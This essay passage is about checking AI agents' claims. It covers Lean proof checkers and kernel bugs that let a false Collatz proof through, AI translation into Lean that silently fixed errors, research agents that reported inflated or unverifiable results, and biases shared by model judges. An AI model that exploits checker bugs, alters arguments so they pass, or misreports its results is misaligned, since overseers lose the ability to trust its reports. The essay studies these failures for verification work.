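The third criterion guards against an agent's library defining an easier statement and naming it `RiemannHypothesis`. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, with a gap where the proof should be. A program called Comparator then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library exactly matched the one in this file, and a second program gave the same result.

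Comparator also takes a list of permitted axioms, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Without this list, an agent could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one step. Lean code also compiles, with a warning, when `sorry` replaces a missing proof. But Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on shows that the proof is incomplete. Alpöge's theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

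Several checkers, including nanoda and con-leche, read the exported proof for the fourth criterion. If every thread was busy throughout, nanoda's 28-minute run used about 37 hours of processor time and con-leche's three-minute run used about 3.5 hours.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it after five hours. The theorem statements were identical to those in the original, so nobody had to vet them again.

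### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel is itself a program, and it has had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong.

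*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's lead developer, explains the bug. In Lean, people define a new type by listing rules for building its members. A tree, for instance, can be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the smaller trees sit inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If none of the building rules used a parameter of the definition, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what was in it. Someone could put a badly typed expression there and use it to prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

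On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to its essentials and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

People run independent checkers to catch kernel bugs like this one, but a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof. Although it checked the part the kernel skipped, an unrelated bug in nanoda let through the expression hidden there. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

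If each of two checkers missed one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss one in a million. That estimate doesn't apply if the prover searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both checkers, or if the checkers share a design. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had ported that part from the kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some counterexamples. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all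 of them. These counterexamples came from a deliberate search rather than from false proofs that someone had presented as real, but they show that a second checker can help.

Paulson's other argument is stronger. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining types, whereas Isabelle derives the equivalent from a few basic axioms outside its kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code he would keep out of the kernel. He adds that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

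### Checkers that come with a proof

After the July bugs, some people worried that an agent might find it easier to exploit the kernel than to prove a hard theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked. He still wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof.

His first attempt justified each step it took in a simpler logical system, much as a certifying algorithm supplies a witness with each answer. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Its replacement, con-leche, doesn't need to justify each proof this way, because Breitner and Claude proved the program correct once. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes their theorem, which is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which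 all of it is true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The program checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Some things must still be taken on trust. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which is slightly circular. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

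Finally, a bug in the compiler or the runtime could make con-leche behave differently from the program in the proof. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. To pass both versions, a false proof would probably need matching bugs in two unrelated compilers or runtimes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a runtime bug in Lean's handling of text to make a nonsensical proof show up as checked, although the kernel's logic was sound.

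The Lean Kernel Arena, which tests competing proof checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject. This puts soundness before completeness, which makes sense when a user whose valid proof is rejected only has to try another checker.

### When the written argument is not the one that Lean checked

An agent may write a proof in ordinary prose, translate it into Lean and report that Lean has confirmed the argument. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, Lean has confirmed the theorem, but the prose proof may still be wrong.

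Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain how this happens. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it can change the argument to make that happen. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they rank above any in the standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. This limit applies to handling all possible texts, so a few experts can still agree on what two lines of Mathlib mean.

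*LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a dozen cases a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit. The faithful translation wouldn't compile, so the system corrected the mistake without flagging it, although it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. A reader looking for errors in an argument therefore has most reason to distrust the translations of incorrect steps, but doesn't yet know which steps those are.

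Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority, and would not claim to know that a theorem is true before studying the proof. This is a serious objection for mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis holds. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. But someone who only needs to know whether an agent's theorem is true doesn't need the explanation, and anyone with a large enough computer can test Lean's result.

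### Specifications for software

A program's specification plays the same role as a theorem's formal statement, so once a program is proved to meet its specification, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the specification is right. No checker can compare the specification with what people want, because that isn't written down in a form a program could use.

Suppose an agent writes a routine to sort payslips by employee number and proves that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A routine that returns an empty list satisfies this. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a routine can still satisfy it by returning the first payslip over and over. The specification is right only once it also requires the output to contain the same payslips as the input, each the same number of times.

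An easy way to find holes in a specification is to try to satisfy it with a useless program, as here. Another is to prove something that ought to follow from it, as Loeffler and Stoll did with their theorem about primes. It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the specification and keeps it where people will read it. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a team at Google is building a tool that lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their Rust code, beside the functions they describe.

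Sorting a list is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what it means, just as mathematicians have agreed since the nineteenth century on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Correct overtime pay at a particular company is harder to specify because the person who knows the rules may not be able to read a specification written in Lean. Someone also has to reread the specification whenever the overtime rules change.

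## Judgements about evidence and causes

An empirical judgement goes beyond any record, for instance by naming a cause, generalising from a few cases, forecasting an event or interpreting an experiment. The payroll agent could write "requests are now faster in every office" after timing two offices, or "the service will cope with the year-end rush". A developer can check the generalisation by timing more offices, and the forecast by waiting until January. A causal claim is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, "lock contention caused the earlier slowdown" implies that the service would have been fast without the contention.

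### Four ways to check a cause

Suppose the agent cites a trace, a timed record of what each part of the old service was doing. A reviewer could run any of these checks, in rising order of cost:

1. Inspect the trace (minutes). It may show that slow requests spent most of their time waiting for a lock. It doesn't show why other requests held the lock for so long, or whether the agent picked an unusual trace.
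2. Rerun the measurement (hours). If lock waits and slow responses appear together again under a similar load, the trace wasn't a fluke. But something else, such as an overloaded disk, could be causing both.
3. Remove the contention and measure again (days). If the service becomes fast, the slowdown depended on the contention, at least in the developer's reconstruction. But the change may have had a side effect, such as restarting a server that was short of memory, and the slowdown may have depended on other things too.
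4. Test rival causes (days to weeks). The reviewer changes each suspected cause, separately and in combination. A cause that nobody suspected can still escape.

To see what the fourth check adds, suppose the old service also ran a backup during office hours. A developer measures the median response time with and without each suspect:

| | Backup running | Backup moved to the night |
|---|---|---|
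| Old locking | 900 ms | 170 ms |
| Contention removed | 190 ms | 150 ms |

The agent's claim passes the third check because removing the contention brings the median below 200 milliseconds. But rescheduling the backup also brings it below 200. Removing the contention saves 710 milliseconds while the backup is running and only 20 when it isn't, so the slowdown required both. The agent's claim isn't exactly false, but a manager who relied on it might pay for new locking code when rescheduling the backup would have been enough.

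With *k* suspected causes, each present or absent, there are 2ᵏ combinations to measure, or 1,024 for ten causes. Measuring them all is usually impractical, so the reviewer has to judge which rival explanations are plausible.

Agents don't reliably look for rival explanations. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in cloud systems, describes agents that blamed the component with the most conspicuous symptoms. An agent can also create misleading evidence, for instance by testing a connection on the wrong port and taking the resulting failure for a symptom. Other agents named the right cause without verifying it, which checking their answers against the answer key would not reveal. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found that anchoring on an early explanation and choosing evidence arbitrarily were strong predictors of wrong diagnoses. A reader who can't run an experiment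 can still look in the transcript for rival explanations that the agent ruled out.

### Replication

Scientists check findings by replication, which means getting the result again without relying on the word of the people who reported it. Someone can rerun the original code on the original data (many researchers call this reproduction), write new code from the published description, or collect new data. A rerun shows only that the code gives the reported number. New code can also expose bugs in the original, and new data can show that the result held only for one sample.

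Researchers can make their results much easier to reproduce by releasing their materials. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce machine-learning papers. The best agent tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code. An agent's failure doesn't show that a paper is wrong, and stronger models would presumably do better.

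AI systems now produce research papers, but often without releasing what a reader needs to check them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate some or all of a research project. Twenty released their code, but only nine released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that let someone repeat a program's random choices. Without a trace, a reader who has the code still can't tell what the system actually ran. The survey cites an audit in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks and the auditor could verify none of them.

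Nine of the systems used the results of one experiment to choose the next. Seven based the choice on their own score or another internal signal, and for an eighth, the released material didn't show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that doesn't use a language model, relied on an outside check, a physical measurement. The figures for released materials are more reliable than this classification of autonomy, because a second coder who read only abstracts agreed with 90% of the labels for materials but half of those for autonomy. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code runs.

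In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the code from one system, AutoSOTA, which tries to improve on published AI models and has released 188 repositories of agent-written reports, code and results. Three Claude models suggested possible mismatches between each report and its code, and three of the researchers verified them. Agents then reran the experiments, and people examined the records and retried them by hand where necessary.

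| Result of the audit | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Too incomplete to audit | 92 |
| Numbers reproduced, and the report matched the code | 25 |
| Numbers reproduced, but the report didn't match the code | 8 |
| Numbers not reproduced, and the report didn't match the code | 20 |
| Numbers not reproduced, but no mismatch found | 43 |

The 63 repositories whose numbers didn't reproduce aren't necessarily wrong. In one, the file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved by mistake, so the auditors couldn't run the full experiment. The eight that reproduced despite a mismatch are more worrying, because a reviewer who only reran the code would have accepted them. The audit also found seven cases of leakage, in which test data or answers influence training or tuning. Leakage can inflate a score, and rerunning the code reproduces the inflated score.

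Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found a similar pattern in 75 papers by five research systems. For one system, DeepScientist, reruns matched the reported score in 11 of 12 papers, but only 5 of 15 papers described the method that the code used. In the twelfth paper, the agent had written that a higher cost was better, so the worst result looked like the best. For another system, AI Scientist-v2, scores matched in only 5 of 12 papers, partly because it reported favourable scores from side experiments. In one case it reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. The researchers' own system did best, matching in all 12 papers, so an outside group should repeat the comparison.

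A measurement can be recorded perfectly and still be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe social-science simulations in which language models stand in for human subjects. In replications of human studies, the simulated effects went in the right direction but were too large. Rerunning such a simulation with the same seed would reproduce the exaggeration exactly, and only data from real people would reveal it.

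### Breaking a judgement into small facts

A checker can ask many narrow questions about what an agent did and combine the answers by fixed rules, instead of asking a model for one verdict on everything. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps, starting from the trajectory, which is the sequence of the agent's actions and their results.

1. A language model breaks the user's instructions into questions that each need one small fact from the trajectory.
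2. Ordinary code reads the facts that are already in labelled fields, such as prices. A language model extracts the rest and sees only the relevant part of the trajectory.
3. The system writes rules that combine these atomic facts, in the verification language Dafny.
4. A solver called Z3, which resembles a SAT solver but also handles numbers, decides whether the facts satisfy every rule.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total passes the budget rule, but the booking fails the date rule, which requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival.

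That rule is weaker than the user's request. It would accept a hotel booking that starts on 18 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Like a proof checker, the solver can't detect a mistake in the rule itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the work of seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying judge. These are the average accuracies on three benchmarks:

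| Benchmark | What the judge has to detect | Model alone | Model that can run Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | Broken requirements in delivery, shop and travel tasks | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | Invented results where the agent should have admitted failure | 65% | 75% | 94% |

Zhou and colleagues give the average gain over a model acting as judge as 16.6%, although the 21 gains in their main results average 17.7 percentage points. The gain is about 11 points against a judge that could write and run Python checks, so some of the benefit comes from letting a program do the arithmetic. They argue that a formal proof is better than a script because it covers every possible input. That advantage matters little for a single booking, where the facts are fixed and a script can compare two dates just as reliably.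 A formal proof may help more by requiring every rule to be written down.

The accuracy figures also measure agreement with other models. The "true" label for each trajectory was a majority vote of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. This leaves it unclear how often the labels were right, but it doesn't explain why FormalJudge beat the other methods, which used the same judge.

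Decomposition makes errors easier to find, since a reviewer can compare one date with one booking, but the model still has to extract the facts correctly. If it gets each fact right 98% of the time, independently, it will get all 20 facts in a set right only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors came from extracting facts or breaking down the instructions.

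Someone also has to decide whether the facts are enough to support the claim, and when the claim is about a cause, that decision is most of the judgement. A reviewer could break the claim about lock contention into three facts: the service was slow before the change, it was fast afterwards, and nothing else changed. The first two are in the logs. To check the third, somebody must compare two versions of the service and decide which differences matter. In the backup example all three facts are true, so the solver would accept a diagnosis that leaves out the backup, and adding more facts won't help until somebody suspects the backup.

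### Language models as judges

Nobody will run an experiment to check most judgements in agents' reports, but a language model can assess the evidence instead. On some tasks, the best models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. On average, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, which had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The model fell short of the experts' agreement only on soundness, the quality closest to whether a judgement is right. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. A model judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs, so the 68% is imprecise.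 When experts agree this little, matching them is also a weak test of a model's judgement.

How well model judges agree with experts varies by field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found a median agreement with experts of 83%. In one of those studies, agreement was 83% when the judge had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that model judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other more than people did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini could replace an expert in judging answers written by people, but not answers written by models. The sample of reviewers was small, but the result is relevant here because an agent's report is written by a model.

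Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of claims, and a model accepts 90% at random without reading them. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for a model that answers at random and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. On MT-Bench, which asks which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since unrelated raters would have to agree 71% of the time for it to do so. The 85% also leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties.

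On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good score on one kind of question is weak evidence of a good score on another. A company that wants a model to judge its agents' diagnoses should test it on diagnoses of problems whose causes are already known.

#### Known biases

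Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether irrelevant details change a model judge's choice between two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, beyond those that change when the question is repeated. For five models from 2026, it changed at most 6.

The newer judges were still generally less likely to prefer the better answer when it had an emotional tone, an invented citation or padding. Some of this may be reasonable, since Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the citations were implausible and that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

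Asking a judge the same question twice won't reveal a stable bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its verdicts but clearly favoured answers in one position. Swapping the order of the answers before asking again exposes this position bias.

#### Errors that judges share

A panel of different models seems like an obvious remedy, but their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

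*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Here *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. With more judges, the number approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.6, and never reaches three. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

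Using AI judges from different providers may not make their judgements more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

The judge can also share errors with the agent it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given those answers themselves. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider or family. If the payroll agent blames lock contention because that is a common explanation for slow databases, a judge with similar training may accept the diagnosis for the same reason.

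#### When a model judge is worth using

The case for model judges rests on their low cost and wide coverage. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts, while an engineer spending ten minutes on each verdict would need about 167 hours. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, were typically 37 times cheaper than the language models but more biased. These verdicts concerned short answers. Reading an agent's whole record costs more, but a company can still afford to have a model read every judgement and save experiments for a few. A model judge can also catch obvious errors, such as a diagnosis that contradicts the agent's trace.

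The case against using judges is that reading doesn't produce new evidence. A judge that sees only the agent's trace can't tell whether moving the backup would have fixed the service, however carefully it reasons. Ding and colleagues argue that panels recover only part of the independence a judge lacks, and that attaching confidence levels to its verdicts recovers none. They put more trust in an executable test or a measurement that the agent can't write itself.

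A model can still help design that measurement. A developer could ask it for other explanations of the slowdown, and its answer might include the backup. The backup might also come up if a second model argued against the first before a judge. The developer could then move the backup for a day and time the requests.

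## Claims about what is good or acceptable

The payroll agent's last sentence, "This design is the better trade-off for your users", is a value claim, so people could still dispute it after the company had measured everything about the design. "The remaining risk is acceptable" is also a value claim, although engineers often write it as if it were a measurement.

Suppose the agent had two designs to choose from. In the one it chose, a payslip loads in 0.2 seconds, but new bank details take up to an hour to reach the payment system. In the other, new details take effect at once, but a payslip takes 2 seconds to load. The agent expects the delay to send about three salaries a year to an old account, and each of those employees to wait a week for the money. Both claims then have three parts:

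| Part | "This design is the better trade-off for your users" | "The remaining risk is acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Factual assumptions | Payslips load 1.8 seconds faster, and about three salaries a year arrive a week late | About three salaries a year arrive a week late |
| Standard | Faster payslips matter more than three late salaries a year | Up to five late salaries a year are acceptable |
| Application | The faster design does better by this standard | Three is fewer than five |

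The factual assumptions belong in tiers that are easier to check. A developer can time the payslips, and can test the forecast of three late salaries by counting how often employees have changed their bank details just before payday. Applying the standard can be easy too, as when comparing a forecast of three with a limit of five. But if the standard allowed "a reasonable number" of late salaries, somebody would have to judge what was reasonable.

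A reviewer can confirm that the finance director signed a policy setting the standard at no more than five late salaries a year, because the signing is a recorded event. But neither the signature nor any further measurement of the payroll service would show that five is the right limit.

### Four ways to handle the standard

| Approach | What a reviewer then checks | What the reviewer assumes |
|---|---|---|
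| Make the claim conditional on a stated standard | The facts and the application | That the standard is the right one |
| Measure the preferences of the people affected | What the people in the sample chose | That they understood the options and represent everyone affected, and that adding up their choices is fair |
| Score the design against a written rubric | Whether the design meets each criterion | That the criteria and their weights are right |
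| Leave the decision to whoever has the authority | That this person decided, and knew the relevant facts | That the person's authority covers this decision |

An agent can make its claim conditional, without choosing a standard itself, by reporting the point at which the answer changes. If 1,204 employees each open a payslip twice a month, the faster design saves them about 14 hours of waiting a year in total but causes three late salaries. It is therefore better only if avoiding one late salary is worth less than about five hours of waiting. Anyone can check that arithmetic, and most employers would know at once whether avoiding a late salary is worth more or less than that to them. However, the calculation treats 28,896 waits of 1.8 seconds as equivalent to one wait of 14 hours, which is itself a doubtful value claim.

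As with the decision rule in Zhao's conditions for auditable claims, somebody should fix the standard before the agent chooses a design.

The company could instead ask its employees to vote. Counting the votes is easy, but most employees might choose the faster design because each expects to save some time and doesn't expect to be one of the three. A simple vote doesn't measure how much those three lose.

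The result also depends on whom the company asks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed half the time. In the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order because most of the differences cancelled out in the averages, but Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the order. A company choosing between two designs makes only one comparison, so there is no averaging to cancel out a difference.

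#### Rubrics

Once somebody has fixed a rubric, a written list of criteria usually with points for each, applying it can be cheap. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six low-cost model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of grading model explained only 0.2%.

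On twelve of the questions, Lin then removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, which made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, scores rose and the models agreed less. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when graders are interchangeable, fell from 0.888 to 0.628. No people graded these answers, so the models may have made some of the same mistakes. Value claims face a bigger obstacle because they have no official answer, so somebody has to supply a standard before they can be checked easily.

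The weights in a rubric can decide which option wins. Suppose a rubric for the payroll service has four criteria: payslips load within a second, the pages work on a phone, the labels are clear, and salaries arrive on time. The faster design meets the first three and the slower design meets the last two. The faster design wins 3 to 2 if each criterion is worth one point, but loses 6 to 3 if on-time salaries are worth five. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one.

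A rubric can also include the moral judgment that is in dispute. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), the rubric required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified to save the child's mother. That answer clearly broke the rubric, but a reader who finds its argument convincing will think the rubric is wrong.

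Experts readily accept one another's rubrics. Experts wrote weighted criteria for *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, and other experts reviewed the finished lists, with 93.9% agreement that they were valid. But accepting a sensible criterion is easier than coming up with the same one independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), trained graders who used different rubrics on the same business case gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

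#### Leaving the decision to someone else

If the finance director has the authority to accept three late salaries a year on the company's behalf, the agent should describe both designs and leave the choice to the director. A reviewer can check that the director made the choice, and that the memo the director read mentioned the late salaries. But the director can't waive a law that sets a deadline for paying wages, and the employees who go unpaid for a week may not accept that anyone else can take this risk for them.

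### How far qualified people agree

Some of the clearest evidence that experts apply different standards comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes first and shared a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales. Yet their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was only between 0.087 and 0.295, depending on the scale. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could be fatal, than about responses concerning ADHD.

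A low ICC can exaggerate disagreement, because ICC also falls when the responses are very similar. In this study, the ratings typically deviated by about half a point. Measured agreement also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded student research proposals on 36 written criteria, and their agreement was 0.787 on a measure that gives credit for near misses but 0.198 on one that corrects for chance.

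The psychiatrists did apply different standards, though. One scale measured how well a response made clear the limits of what a chatbot can do. The most lenient psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 on this scale, and the strictest gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews, the strictest explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Each applied their own standard consistently, so more practice wouldn't make their grades agree, and averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

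Other disagreements may arise because the question is ambiguous or lacks information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses a test in which physicians mark whether a chatbot's medical answer meets a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. On a subset with extra labels, they disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Better information might therefore remove some of the disagreement, but these categories explained only about 3% of its variation.

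Differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks, whereas the psychiatrists differed persistently. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy. The psychiatry study had only three raters, so it shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are.

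Disagreement among experts limits how well any check can match them. Suppose a share *p* of experts would accept a claim and the rest would reject it. Two experts picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best possible checker always sides with the majority, so it matches a random expert with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If 80% of experts would accept the claim, two experts agree 68% of the time and the best checker matches an expert 80% of the time.

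In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. A model that predicted the majority well could exceed 71.4%, although the paper calls that figure a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels. Even a perfect model would show only what most of these experts preferred. A reviewer who reports that "four of five specialists accepted this risk, and the fifth wanted a lower limit" tells the reader more than a reviewer who reports only that the risk was judged acceptable.

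### From an approval click to meaningful oversight

Checking whether an agent complied with a rule can require a value judgement, because many rules contain a word that calls for one. Suppose company policy requires meaningful human oversight of every change the agent makes to the payroll, and the agent reports that it complied. The log shows that a manager clicked "approve" 50 times, but someone still has to judge whether that oversight was meaningful.

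The company could have the log signed to protect it from tampering, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes for agents that write software. But a signature wouldn't make the log complete or true.

Even a complete and truthful log may leave a legal question open. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can answer such a question only if it connects the recorded events to the relevant legal categories and shows the relation between events on which the answer depends. To establish that a manager was able to intervene, for example, the log must show that the manager had the authority to stop the change and enough time to do so. If the change took effect at 16:02:04 and the manager approved it at 16:02:05, the approval came too late to matter, but a bare list of approvals would not show this.

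Janssen presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, since somebody can still falsify a well-structured record. The argument rests on four worked examples, and a planned experiment to test it with expert panels has not yet taken place. The argument also covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events, and excludes evaluative properties such as fairness. It therefore applies to whether the manager could have intervened, but not to whether the oversight was meaningful, which also depends on how much attention the law demands.

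UK data protection law uses the same word. It treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five things the person should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
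- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training
- take the relevant information into account

Logs, job descriptions and training records can settle much of this. They are weaker evidence of whether the person considered the information, since a manager can leave a page open without reading it. The list is explicitly incomplete, so meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee a favourable finding.

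*Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by the regulator ICO, describes a manager whose software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager studies the green applicants, glances at the red ones and clicks to reject them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, despite the click. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions.

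Courts can also disagree about the same facts. Uber drivers claimed in a Dutch court that software had dismissed them. According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber replied that two employees had to agree on every dismissal after an investigation. It also reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that the drivers hadn't contested Uber's account, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. Two years later the appeal court disagreed. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' side, reports that the judges found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

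An agent shouldn't report a legal finding as if it had read it in the log. It could write that the manager had the authority to reject changes, looked at each of the 50 for a median of four seconds, and approved them all before they took effect. A reviewer can check each of those facts, and a lawyer can then advise on whether four seconds was enough.

### Whether value claims have truths to check

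A court can settle what the law requires, subject to appeal. Philosophers disagree about whether there are comparable facts to discover about what is good.

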